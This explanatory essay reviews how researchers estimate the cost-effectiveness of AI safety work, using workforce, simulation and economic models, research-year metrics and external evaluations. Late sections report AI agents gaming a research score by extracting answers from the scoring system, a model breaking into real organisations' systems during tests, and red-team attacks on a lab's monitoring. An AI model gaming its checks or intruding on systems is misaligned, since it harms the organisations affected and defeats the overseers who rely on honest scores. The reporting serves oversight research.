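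The 0.75% risk figure was a mistake. Hazem had credited it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but one of the group's members pointed out in May 2026 that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and couldn't say where 0.75% had come from. Correcting only this figure lowers the cost to $57 million per basis point.

Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Even under those assumptions, the student's work was estimated to be worth as much as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities, mostly because the calculator counts about 90 billion present and future people. Multiplying the stated inputs gives roughly half as much. The Samotsvety member thought the other inputs looked about right.

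Some informed people are as sceptical as the mistaken figure implies. Hazem cites a forecasting tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while 80 domain experts put it at 3%. The conclusion drawn from the forum's three models was that an additional safety professional removes at least one microdoom on any of them. When the risk is scaled down from 20% to the superforecasters' figure, the diminishing-returns model gives 0.9 microdooms and the linear model 0.2, both below that minimum.

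### Is the next worker worth as much as the average one?

The 2022 post estimated the chance that the whole field averts disaster and divided it by the expected number of researchers. The commenter who suggested doublings objected that this gives the average effect per researcher. A field of 500 people is probably much more than half as likely to succeed as a field of 1,000, so the second 500 add less than the first.

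The post's author accepted the point and added a correction with one input, the share of its total effect that the field would achieve at half its size. The correction assumes that the contribution of each extra person decays exponentially. If the share is 60%, the next person is worth 65% of the average. At 75%, the next person is worth 27% of the average, and at 90%, only 5%. People can at least argue about what half the field would achieve, which they can't do for the marginal effect of researcher number 1,101.

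Sempere's benchmark has the same problem, since it divides the field's total cost by its total effect. On the logarithmic curve, the 351st person achieves about a sixth of what the first 350 did on average. Applying that ratio would raise his median from $26.7 million to about $160 million per basis point. He argues that a donor doesn't have to fund average research. MATS selects its participants carefully, so he expects it to do at least as well as the field as a whole.

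Another commenter thought it hopeless to write down any curve. Returns might increase for a while, because one brilliant researcher may have no chance of solving alignment alone, while a whole company built around that person's ideas might manage it. In that case, the hires that make the team large enough to succeed are worth more than the average hire, and a smooth curve with a fixed gain per doubling doesn't capture this. Alignment research is also so young that there may be no easy problems for the first researchers to use up.

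I think diminishing returns are the better default assumption for a field of over a thousand people, but the case for assuming them is much weaker for a new team of ten.

### Nobody has measured the total

A more basic problem is that the top-down method starts with a made-up number for the field's total effect and divides it among the workers. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that people choosing careers should take this uncertainty more seriously. The post claims that we don't know how effective safety work is, not that the work is bad, and it recommends diversifying across causes and worldviews.

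Dividing a guess about the field's total effect by a headcount can make the guess look more solid than it is. Moving the total from Sempere's lower bound of 0.01% to the Pareto model's 10% multiplies each worker's estimated effect by 1,000. The headcount also depends on who counts as a safety worker. If a new survey found 700 safety workers whom earlier counts had missed, the estimated average effect per person would fall, even though nobody's work had changed.

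Hazem chooses modest inputs and checks whether the result is still large. If it is, rejecting a safety career in favour of donating requires several sceptical beliefs at once, such as that the risk is very low and that the research is almost useless. This approach is sensible, but it works only if the inputs really are modest. Without measurements, 5% per doubling could be far too high. Many of the field's critics also doubt that its effect is positive.

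Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, objected to this style of estimate in 2011. He argued that when a calculation rests mostly on guesses, its result should change our prior beliefs only a little. For example, suppose a funder initially expects safety projects to cost about $1 billion per basis point, give or take a factor of 10. A model then estimates that one project costs $1 million per basis point, give or take a factor of 100. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model deserves a quarter as much weight as the prior belief. The combined estimate is about $250 million per basis point, which makes the project look 4 times as cost-effective as the funder first expected, rather than 1,000 times.

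The prior is hard to choose. Without a record of measured results like the one GiveWell has for health programmes, the $1 billion is itself a guess.

### Staff inside a lab

An average over the whole field assigns the same effect to a policy researcher at a think tank, a doctoral student with a small computing budget and an engineer at a frontier lab. The engineer may be able to study a model before its release, run experiments that cost more than the student's degree, and change how the company trains its next system. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that companies now develop most of the important components of cutting-edge language models. Outsiders can't see these components, so they can't easily work on them.

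A modeller can allow for this by giving lab staff extra weight. Suppose the field has 1,100 people and removes 30 bp, and one lab employs 200 of them. By headcount, the lab's share is 18%, or 5.5 bp. If each of its staff counts as three people elsewhere, its share is 600 out of 1,500, or 40%, which is 12 bp. The total is fixed, so the extra credit comes from everyone else. Each lab worker counts for 2.2 times the field's average, and each outsider for 0.73 times.

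Neither share measures what the world would lose if the lab disbanded its team. On the logarithmic curve, shrinking the field from the equivalent of 1,500 people to 900 would reduce its effect by only 7%, or about 2 bp. The lab could therefore claim 12 bp or 2 bp for the same staff, depending on whether it reported their share of the credit or the difference they made.

The weight of three is invented, and there are reasons to choose a lower one. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the company's commercial side, but that this would probably be different now. Lab staff who spend half their time on features that customers want might have no more effect on existential risk than the doctoral student, despite having better equipment.

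Who the lab hires may matter more than how many people it hires. If ten people account for 70% of the field's effect, as the Pareto model's figures suggest, a lab that employs three of them might deserve more credit than one with 200 ordinary researchers. Many of a lab's recruits will already have worked on safety. Moving a researcher from a non-profit to a lab adds nobody to the field, so the estimate of 49 microdooms for an additional career doesn't apply. If work inside the lab is worth three times as much, the move gains the equivalent of two people. If it is worth the same, the salary the lab pays removes no extra risk unless the non-profit finds a good replacement.

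## Simulations and economic models of risk-reduction spending

The workforce models leave out what else the money could buy, when the danger arrives and how a lab uses its computers. Economists and philosophers have built models that include these factors. Each model still needs an estimate of how much risk a given amount of spending removes, and that estimate largely determines the result.

### Beating bed nets tenfold

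Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a simulation by Laura Duffy, a colleague at the think tank Rethink Priorities, which compares charitable causes. Duffy wanted to know whether reducing existential risk still beats other charity for donors who ignore the far future. Duffy counted only the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that population and quality of life would stay roughly as they are.

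The simulation starts from four inputs, which combine roughly like this:

**expected basis points per $1 billion = p × b × [g − (1 − g) × m]**

Here *p* is the chance that the project affects existential risk at all, and *g* is the chance that the effect, if there is one, is good. A success removes *b* basis points of risk per $1 billion, and a backfire adds *m* times as much risk as a success removes. Suppose a project has a *p* of 90%, a *g* of 55%, a *b* of 4 and an *m* of 0.3. It removes about 1.5 bp per $1 billion in expectation.

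For a risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the average result, a project must achieve at least 1.5 bp per $1 billion, or $667 million per basis point, to do ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bed nets. Duffy used a factor of ten because the estimates are too rough to separate causes that differ by less.

The threshold is easy to reconstruct. Eight billion people living through 150 years is 1.2 trillion years of life, so reducing existential risk by one basis point would save about 120 million years. In Duffy's model, $1 billion spent on bed nets saves about 19 million years of healthy life. To do ten times as well, $1 billion of safety spending would have to save 190 million years, which means reducing risk by 1.6 basis points. Matching bed nets would take only 0.16 basis points, or about $6 billion per basis point. Khorton's figure of $3.5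 billion was lower because it left out everyone not yet born.

Duffy ran twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. These five show the spread:

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if it works | Expected cost per basis point | Value compared with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | $6.7 billion | 0.7 times |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | $625 million | 10 times |
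| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | $139 million | 44 times |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | $145 million | 42 times |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | $1.8 million | 3,500 times |

Duffy considered scenario 11 implausible. According to Clatterbuck, existential risk researchers typically say in surveys that an effective project removes 0.1 to 10 basis points (bp) of risk per $1 billion, or $10 billion to $100 million per basis point. The workforce models give much lower costs. Sempere's median for safety research is $26.7 million per basis point, or 37 bp per $1 billion, and the forum's diminishing-returns model gives about 1,000 bp per $1 billion. People who guess the whole field's effect and divide it up seem to get a far lower cost per basis point than people who are asked about projects directly.

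Duffy's simulation can't show which group is right, because it takes basis points per $1 billion as an input. It converts that figure into years of life, which is useful for comparing causes. It also doesn't account for diminishing returns.

Counting the far future would greatly change the comparison. Clatterbuck also describes a model by another colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, in which a time of perils followed by rapid growth has 110 million times as much value as a future where risk and value per period stay constant.

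### Donors who dislike backfires

Scenarios 7 and 9 are almost equally good on average. In scenario 7, the project has an 81% chance of lowering risk, a 9% chance of raising it and a 10% chance of doing nothing. In scenario 9, it has an 11% chance of lowering risk, a 9% chance of raising it and an 80% chance of doing nothing. The averages are close only because successes in scenario 9 are about ten times as large as those in scenario 7. Backfires in scenario 9 are also about ten times as large.

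A donor who particularly dislikes wasting money or making things worse will rank scenarios 7 and 9 very differently. Even a slight aversion makes every scenario with a 45% chance of backfiring, if it has any effect, worse than doing nothing. Scenario 9 drops from 42 times as good as bed nets to less than zero, while scenario 7 stays positive. However, most of the plausible projects that seldom backfire lose their large advantage over bed nets and end up within a factor of ten of them.

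Duffy also modelled donors who give credit for changing the probability of catastrophe, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened, but dislike being unsure how much they changed it. If that dislike is strong, only two of the plausible scenarios still beat bed nets, and in both the project is 90% likely to have an effect and 90% likely to have a good one. By contrast, donors who most want to avoid the worst possible worlds, including one where humanity dies out, value existential risk work more than risk-neutral donors do.

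A 45% chance that safety work backfires may seem less excessive given Sempere's point that the rationality community, an online movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who thinks those companies made AI more dangerous would count that involvement as a recent and very large backfire.

### A slip in the default inputs

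Rethink Priorities also built the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a browser-based tool that lets users change the inputs. Sempere reports that the tool's default existential risk project reduces risk by 0.6% for $8–20 billion, and gives the cost as $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133–333 million per basis point. For Sempere's figures to be right, the project would have to reduce risk by 5,000 basis points, which is half the maximum possible risk.

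The slip changes what a funder should do, because the project would pass Sempere's lower threshold of $5.4 million per basis point at $1.6–4 million, but its correct cost is 25 to 62 times that threshold. The project still does 20 to 50 times as much good as bed nets on Duffy's scale, and its cost is around the level Linch would have funded in 2021. Sempere adds that the project might have a negative outcome, which would raise the expected cost.

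Allowing for failure can change the estimated cost per basis point far more than this. One set of inputs in the tool gives a project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, the chance that the effect is good is 70%, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. On average, the project achieves 1.6% of what a success would. If a success costs $10 million per basis point, the expected cost is about $600 million per basis point.

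Rethink Priorities has built a newer model that rates whole funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support. Users can spread their confidence over several worldviews, but Rethink Priorities still has to enter each fund's cost-effectiveness.

### What a country should be willing to pay

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, spreading that sum over the period could justify spending 5–10% of income every year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

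If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth $340 billion to the United States. Achieving that reduction may cost far less. The $340 billion value is 510 times Duffy's threshold of $667 million, mainly because bed nets save lives for far less than $10 million each.

To work out how much to spend, Jones has to assume how well spending works. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which they face a single risk of extinction. If they spend *x* on safety, the risk is:

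**δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]**

The starting risk is *δ*₀, and *φ* is the share of it that money could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, *α*, is hard to picture, so Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on safety. In the baseline case, the starting risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part, and the danger comes in ten years. Spending one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second cuts it to 0.625%.

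The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population as large as today's.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the removable share of it ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million.

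| | Main simulation | Also counting a future population as large as today's | Starting risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs that justify at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs that justify no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

One per cent of GDP is about $290 billion a year. The runs that justify no spending mostly combine low risk with ineffective spending.

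These results have a problem, which is clearest in basis points (bp). In the baseline case, spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, removes 25 bp of risk at an average of $1.2 trillion each. Even the first costs about $830 billion, but a basis point is worth only $340 billion, so on these assumptions the country shouldn't spend anything.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the January 2025 draft. Jones measures spending against income over the whole ten-year period but measures the value of a life against one year's consumption, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. As a result, the recommended spending is 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates about two thirds of the removable risk, although by the draft's own figures eliminating all of that risk is worth only 60% of one year's GDP. With matching units, the best level of spending in the baseline case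 is zero, and a rough recalculation suggests that only about a sixth of the runs in the main simulation justify any spending. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most scenarios.

The corrected model still supports heavy spending if the risk is higher. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%, and a 10% risk justifies spending roughly 15.8% of GDP, the share that the draft gives for a 1% risk. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

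Nobody has measured how spending a year's GDP would affect AI risk. The baseline's estimates for the first few billion dollars are also very pessimistic. Its first basis point of risk reduction costs about 31,000 times Sempere's median for safety research, because the exponential curve, unlike the workforce model's logarithmic one, has no cheap early opportunities. Jones's curve might suit a country deciding whether to devote much of its economy to reducing AI risk, but it is a poor guide to what a lab's next $100 million would achieve.

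### Who pays when everyone benefits?

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that people will pay close to the value of the lives at stake. As a test case, she uses US spending on detecting and deflecting asteroids, which a generous estimate puts at $3 billion. She guesses that this halved the risk of a devastating strike on the country, a reduction of 0.12 bp over ten years. The country therefore paid about $25 billion per basis point, or $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones's approach would suggest.

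Part of the explanation may be that when the United States pays to make AI safer, other countries benefit without contributing. Chevalier worries that some might take more risks in response, especially if the United States slows its own AI development and leaves them an opening.

A company has even less reason to pay. Suppose a lab has 10,000 staff and owners, who each value their own life at $10 million. Reducing the risk by one basis point is worth $10 million to the group and $340 billion to the country. If they considered only their own survival, they would turn down almost every safety project that the country would want them to fund. Jones notes that labs' actions have huge effects on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

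### Moving a lab's computing to safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026, posted in October and revised in November) models how a lab divides its computing among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its computing for capability research, which makes its models more powerful, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. The lab's stock of computing doubles every six months.

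Capability research speeds up with the square root of the computing it uses, so halving its share slows progress to 71% of its previous pace. More powerful models also do research faster. The danger, a permanent loss of human control over AI, grows as the models improve. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and Gan multiplies all later danger by e^(−*S*). Each month, *S* grows by:

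**0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)]**

At the normal 5% safety share, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing; the lab might get it by watching how its deployed models behave. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share. A year at 5% brings *S* to 1.03, which cuts later danger by 64%, while a year at 14.8% brings it to 1.40, for a cut of 75%.

Gan then asks how far a regulator could lower the risk if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, or about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50% share, so no new model is delayed.

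| Use of computing | If full-speed risk is 75% | If it is 25% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for safety throughout | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| More for safety early on, less later | 51.0% | 13.8% | 2.6% |
| Basis points removed by the best plan | 2,399 | 1,124 | 239 |

The best plan starts by putting more than a third of all computing into safety and gradually cuts the share to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early safety research protects against nearly all future danger. Customers also lose less service, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

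In all three columns, customers lose the same services and the total danger accumulated over the takeoff falls by nearly half. The number of basis points differs tenfold only because the starting risk differs.

Gan's model measures services with an index that has no dollar value. If customers valued the takeoff-period services at $200 billion, the sacrifice would cost them $23 billion, and the three columns would give about $10 million, $20 million and $96 million per basis point. The model also assumes a single lab that creates all of the risk. With several labs, one company's safety research would address only part of the risk unless the others used the results.

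### Where the fall from 75% to 51% comes from

The most important input is the productivity of safety research, the 0.086 in the formula. Gan derived it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. In that example, the risk of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% under a regime where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with the stock of computing frozen and safety research continuing as normal. Gan then chose the productivity that would make the pause cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

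Gan calls this treatment a modelling assumption in an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), and warns in another companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. The 25% case doesn't test the productivity figure, because Gan scaled the pause's effect to match and left productivity unchanged.

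Even if the figure for the pause is right, it applies to extra time, not extra computing. The benefit of extra computing depends on a separate assumption that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing. Under that assumption, raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by 36%. If the fraction were nine tenths, the same increase would speed it up by only 7%.

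Lower productivity makes a bigger difference. In one test, Gan cut it to a quarter and left the underlying danger unchanged. This also makes ordinary safety research less protective, so the full-speed risk rises to 97.9%. Devoting a steady 14.5% of computing to safety lowers that risk only to 96.8%, a reduction of 117 bp, compared with 1,695 bp at the original productivity. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff, the reduction is only 73 bp.

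A little evidence supports some of the other inputs. Gan cites one lab whose computing costs doubled about every six months in the year to mid-2026, though it was among the fastest-growing companies. Labs have also published partial figures on how they divide their computing. No observations support the productivity figure or the assumed way danger rises with capability. As Gan writes, "Matching the target does not validate the hazard functions". A real test would have to measure how much particular safety work reduces the danger, not just count papers.

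Gan's main question is whether a lab should take extra computing for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait. In the baseline case, customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5% of the lab's computing once the takeoff is over. Otherwise the lab should also slow its capability research. This threshold is the same whether the risk at full speed is 5% or 90%.

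The best source of computing for extra safety research depends on how the lab divides its computing at the start. If capability research takes more than 64%, cutting it by one percentage point causes so little delay that the lab should take the computing from there, however much customers could use. If capability research takes less than 42%, the lab should take the computing from customers, even if they couldn't use any of the computing that becomes free at the end.

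## Research output and test results as substitutes for risk estimates

Nobody can observe how much existential risk a safety project removes, so some evaluators count things they can observe, such as years of research, papers or failed tests. This avoids the guess that dominates the workforce and economic models. But a lab can produce a lot of research, and its models can pass many tests, while the risk hardly changes.

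### Ten ways to rate a project

In his piece on thresholds, Sempere also ranks ten ways of judging work on existential risk:

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimates of risk removed | With effort | Maybe |
| Comparing the relative value of projects | Yes | Maybe |
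| Intermediate outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation |
| Scoring rubrics | Yes | No |

A randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the project and some without. Even then, it could count the same benefit twice. Suppose a lab's monitoring software and an outside team's stress tests together remove 2 bp, but neither removes any risk without the other. Separate trials would show a 2 bp reduction from each, or 4 bp in total. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging what each contributor adds across every possible order of joining, which gives each 1 bp. Calculating them would take even more copies of the world. As a rough substitute, Sempere suggests reducing the credit in proportion to the number of people, or steps, that the result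 depends on.

A natural experiment could compare the applicants a fellowship barely accepted with those it barely rejected. That might work for a programme with several cohorts, but not for a lab, which has only one safety department.

Sempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers, insights or mentoring, each adjusted for quality. He hopes these rise roughly in line with a project's final effect. The method works best when two projects produce the same kind of output. To compare ten good papers with a year of mentoring, the evaluator has to decide how much each is worth, which takes the same sort of judgement as estimating risk directly.

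### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released a detailed version of this approach for programmes that bring people into safety research. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Weights convert other work into this unit:

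**QARYs = years of work × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × time discount**

Each weight is an exchange rate. If the evaluator would swap two hours of a doctoral student's time for one hour of a scientist's, the student's scientist-equivalence is 0.5. A year of that student's work on a topic three times as relevant as adversarial robustness counts as 1.5 QARYs. The Center discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so the same work done a year from now counts as 1.2 QARYs.

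A programme's score is the number of QARYs it adds per $1 million:

**cost-effectiveness = (QARYs with the programme − QARYs without it) ÷ cost in millions of dollars**

One of the programmes was a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. It cost $110,000, and the Center estimated that it added 360 QARYs. That is about 3,300 QARYs per $1 million, or roughly $300 for a year of research. The Center estimated that a hypothetical $35,000 workshop would add 250 QARYs, so the last $75,000 added only 110, at about $680 each.

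These prices are surprisingly low. If each of the 1,100 people in the field produced one QARY a year, 360 QARYs would be a third of the field's annual output, for about the cost of one employee. The estimate may be right if a workshop can redirect many established researchers for years, but the final figure doesn't show how much it depends on this prediction about their careers.

The relevance weight can matter even more. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find hidden malicious behaviour in models, cost $65,000 and added an estimated 26 QARYs. The Center estimated 490 QARYs for a similar hypothetical contest on stopping models from seeking power, with $15,000 less in prize money. Smaller prizes wouldn't attract more entrants, so the nineteenfold increase must come from the Center judging the topic more relevant.

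People also disagree about timing. The Center argues that early researchers shape a young field, so it values one research year today at about six done eight years from now. Someone who thinks safety research gets 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would value a research year today at 0.23 of one done eight years from now. The two views differ by a factor of 26 on the value of training a student who will finish a doctorate in eight years.

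The Center considered using basis points. It accepted that they would make programmes easier to compare, but thought they required strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes. Evidence about how many researchers a programme reaches and what they then work on is easier to find and available sooner.

A crude conversion shows why the Center was wary. At $100,000 per worker a year, Sempere's median of $26.7 million per basis point implies about 267 years of work. At that rate, the NeurIPS workshop removed 1.3 basis points for $110,000, or about $82,000 per basis point, which is 1/66 of the price at which Sempere would fund a project enthusiastically. The conversion combines an optimistic estimate of research years with a guess about the whole field's effect, and combining them makes neither more reliable.

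QARYs don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a lab's spending on a policy office scores zero whatever the office achieves. The Center suggests that measures closer to research output, such as highly cited papers, might suit research labs better. But those measures would miss a monitoring system that a lab never describes in public, which may be its most useful safety work.

### Nine agents and two researchers

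In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that makes research years an awkward unit for measuring a lab's output. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents an open alignment problem and compared their results with those of two human researchers.

The problem is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on the correct answers would give 80%, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

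The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. The nine agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared the results. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method scored 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who put in far fewer hours and only tuned earlier methods. Still, the agents' result was more than four times as good, and it cost only $18,000. How many research years did Anthropic get for that money?

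| How to count the agents' work | Research years | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent-hour equals a scientist's hour | 0.4 | $45,000 |
| Two people would have matched it in six months | 1 | $18,000 |
| Two people would have matched it in five years | 10 | $1,800 |

Nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they would have reached it at all. The scientist-equivalence weight was meant for comparing students with scientists, whose output on a given problem might differ by a factor of about ten. For AI agents the weight could be almost anything, and it will change with each new model.

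On the most cautious count in the table, $18 million spent on such agents would buy 400 research years, more than a third of the annual output of 1,100 people. Risk probably wouldn't fall in proportion. When the team didn't give each agent a different starting point, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Wen and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to replace proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If they are right, value would shift from running experiments to working out how to check results, and a lab could add hundreds of research years without adding much of the evaluation work it needs.

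Anthropic chose the problem because it was unusually easy to automate. A computer can score each attempt against known answers, which isn't possible for a question such as whether a model is hiding its goals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the result is "certainly not a sign" that models have become general-purpose alignment scientists.

The agents' methods were also less effective in other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The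 team suspects the result was weak because it used a simple way of reading the model's preferences. A single trial isn't enough to tell, but a lab that measured progress in research years would already have recorded a gain.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The team had predicted none of these tricks, but it was able to catch and disqualify the entries because people understood the task well enough to recognise cheating.

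Newer models are better at research, so the price of automated work has probably fallen since April. Open-ended work is harder to judge. In June, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that the model chose poor measures of success (METR, 2026). Those choices matter a lot in safety research, where researchers often have to decide what to measure before anyone can score the result.

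### Low risk for the wrong reason

An evaluator could skip research output and ask whether the lab's models are dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The change doesn't mean that Anthropic's safety work failed. If risk would have risen from 1 bp to 20 bp without that work but rose only to 5 bp with it, the work prevented 15 bp of risk. A low rating doesn't show that the work succeeded either, because the models might have been safe without it.

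In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

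For anyone estimating cost-effectiveness, the reason for the low risk is more important than the rating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab's model is seriously misaligned, and the lab spends $500 million on safeguards. What the money achieves depends on whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and on how often the safeguards would stop it:

| | Chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | Share the safeguards would stop | Risk removed | Cost per basis point |
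|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 bp | $1 billion |
| More capable model, safeguards still work | 20% | 50% | 100 bp | $5 million |
| More capable model, safeguards mostly fail | 20% | 5% | 10 bp | $50 million |

With the limited model, the total risk is half a basis point, but it would be only 1 basis point without any safeguards, so the risk is low mainly because the model is limited. If METR is right about Anthropic's July models, most of the return on the company's safety spending so far has to come from its effect on later, more capable models. That effect could be large, because a lab needs time to build monitoring and learn where it fails, or small if the methods stop working on models that are better at evading them.

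Safety arguments that rest on a model's limited capability are also getting harder to confirm. METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities with its 38 hard software tasks, though it thought the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. According to the same blog post, Anthropic's models now do so well on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests no longer show how capable the models are. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

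METR's agreement should also change an observer's mind only modestly, because the reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose the observer initially puts a 20% probability on the risk being high. If a review like this would find low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a finding of low risk lowers that probability only to 14%.

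### What embedded evaluators could check

Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto it, though the company made no redactions. Other METR work has relied on similarly limited access. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days to test the model and drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

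In October Anthropic began giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

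Such evaluators could check several inputs to a cost-effectiveness estimate. Payroll and computing records would show what the lab spends on safety, if everyone agreed on what counts. Planning documents might show whether a product team would have paid for the work anyway, which affects the counterfactual share. Evaluators could also plant attacks and count how many the lab's monitoring catches. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. If the monitoring caught 80 of 100 planted attacks, that would be evidence of a relative reduction in risk, but only for attacks like those the evaluators thought of.

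Outside scrutiny can also turn up incidents that a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. They noticed only while gathering material for METR that they had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

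No company document contains the baseline risk. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Even if it closed that gap completely, an evaluator such as METR would be as uncertain about the baseline risk as Anthropic is.

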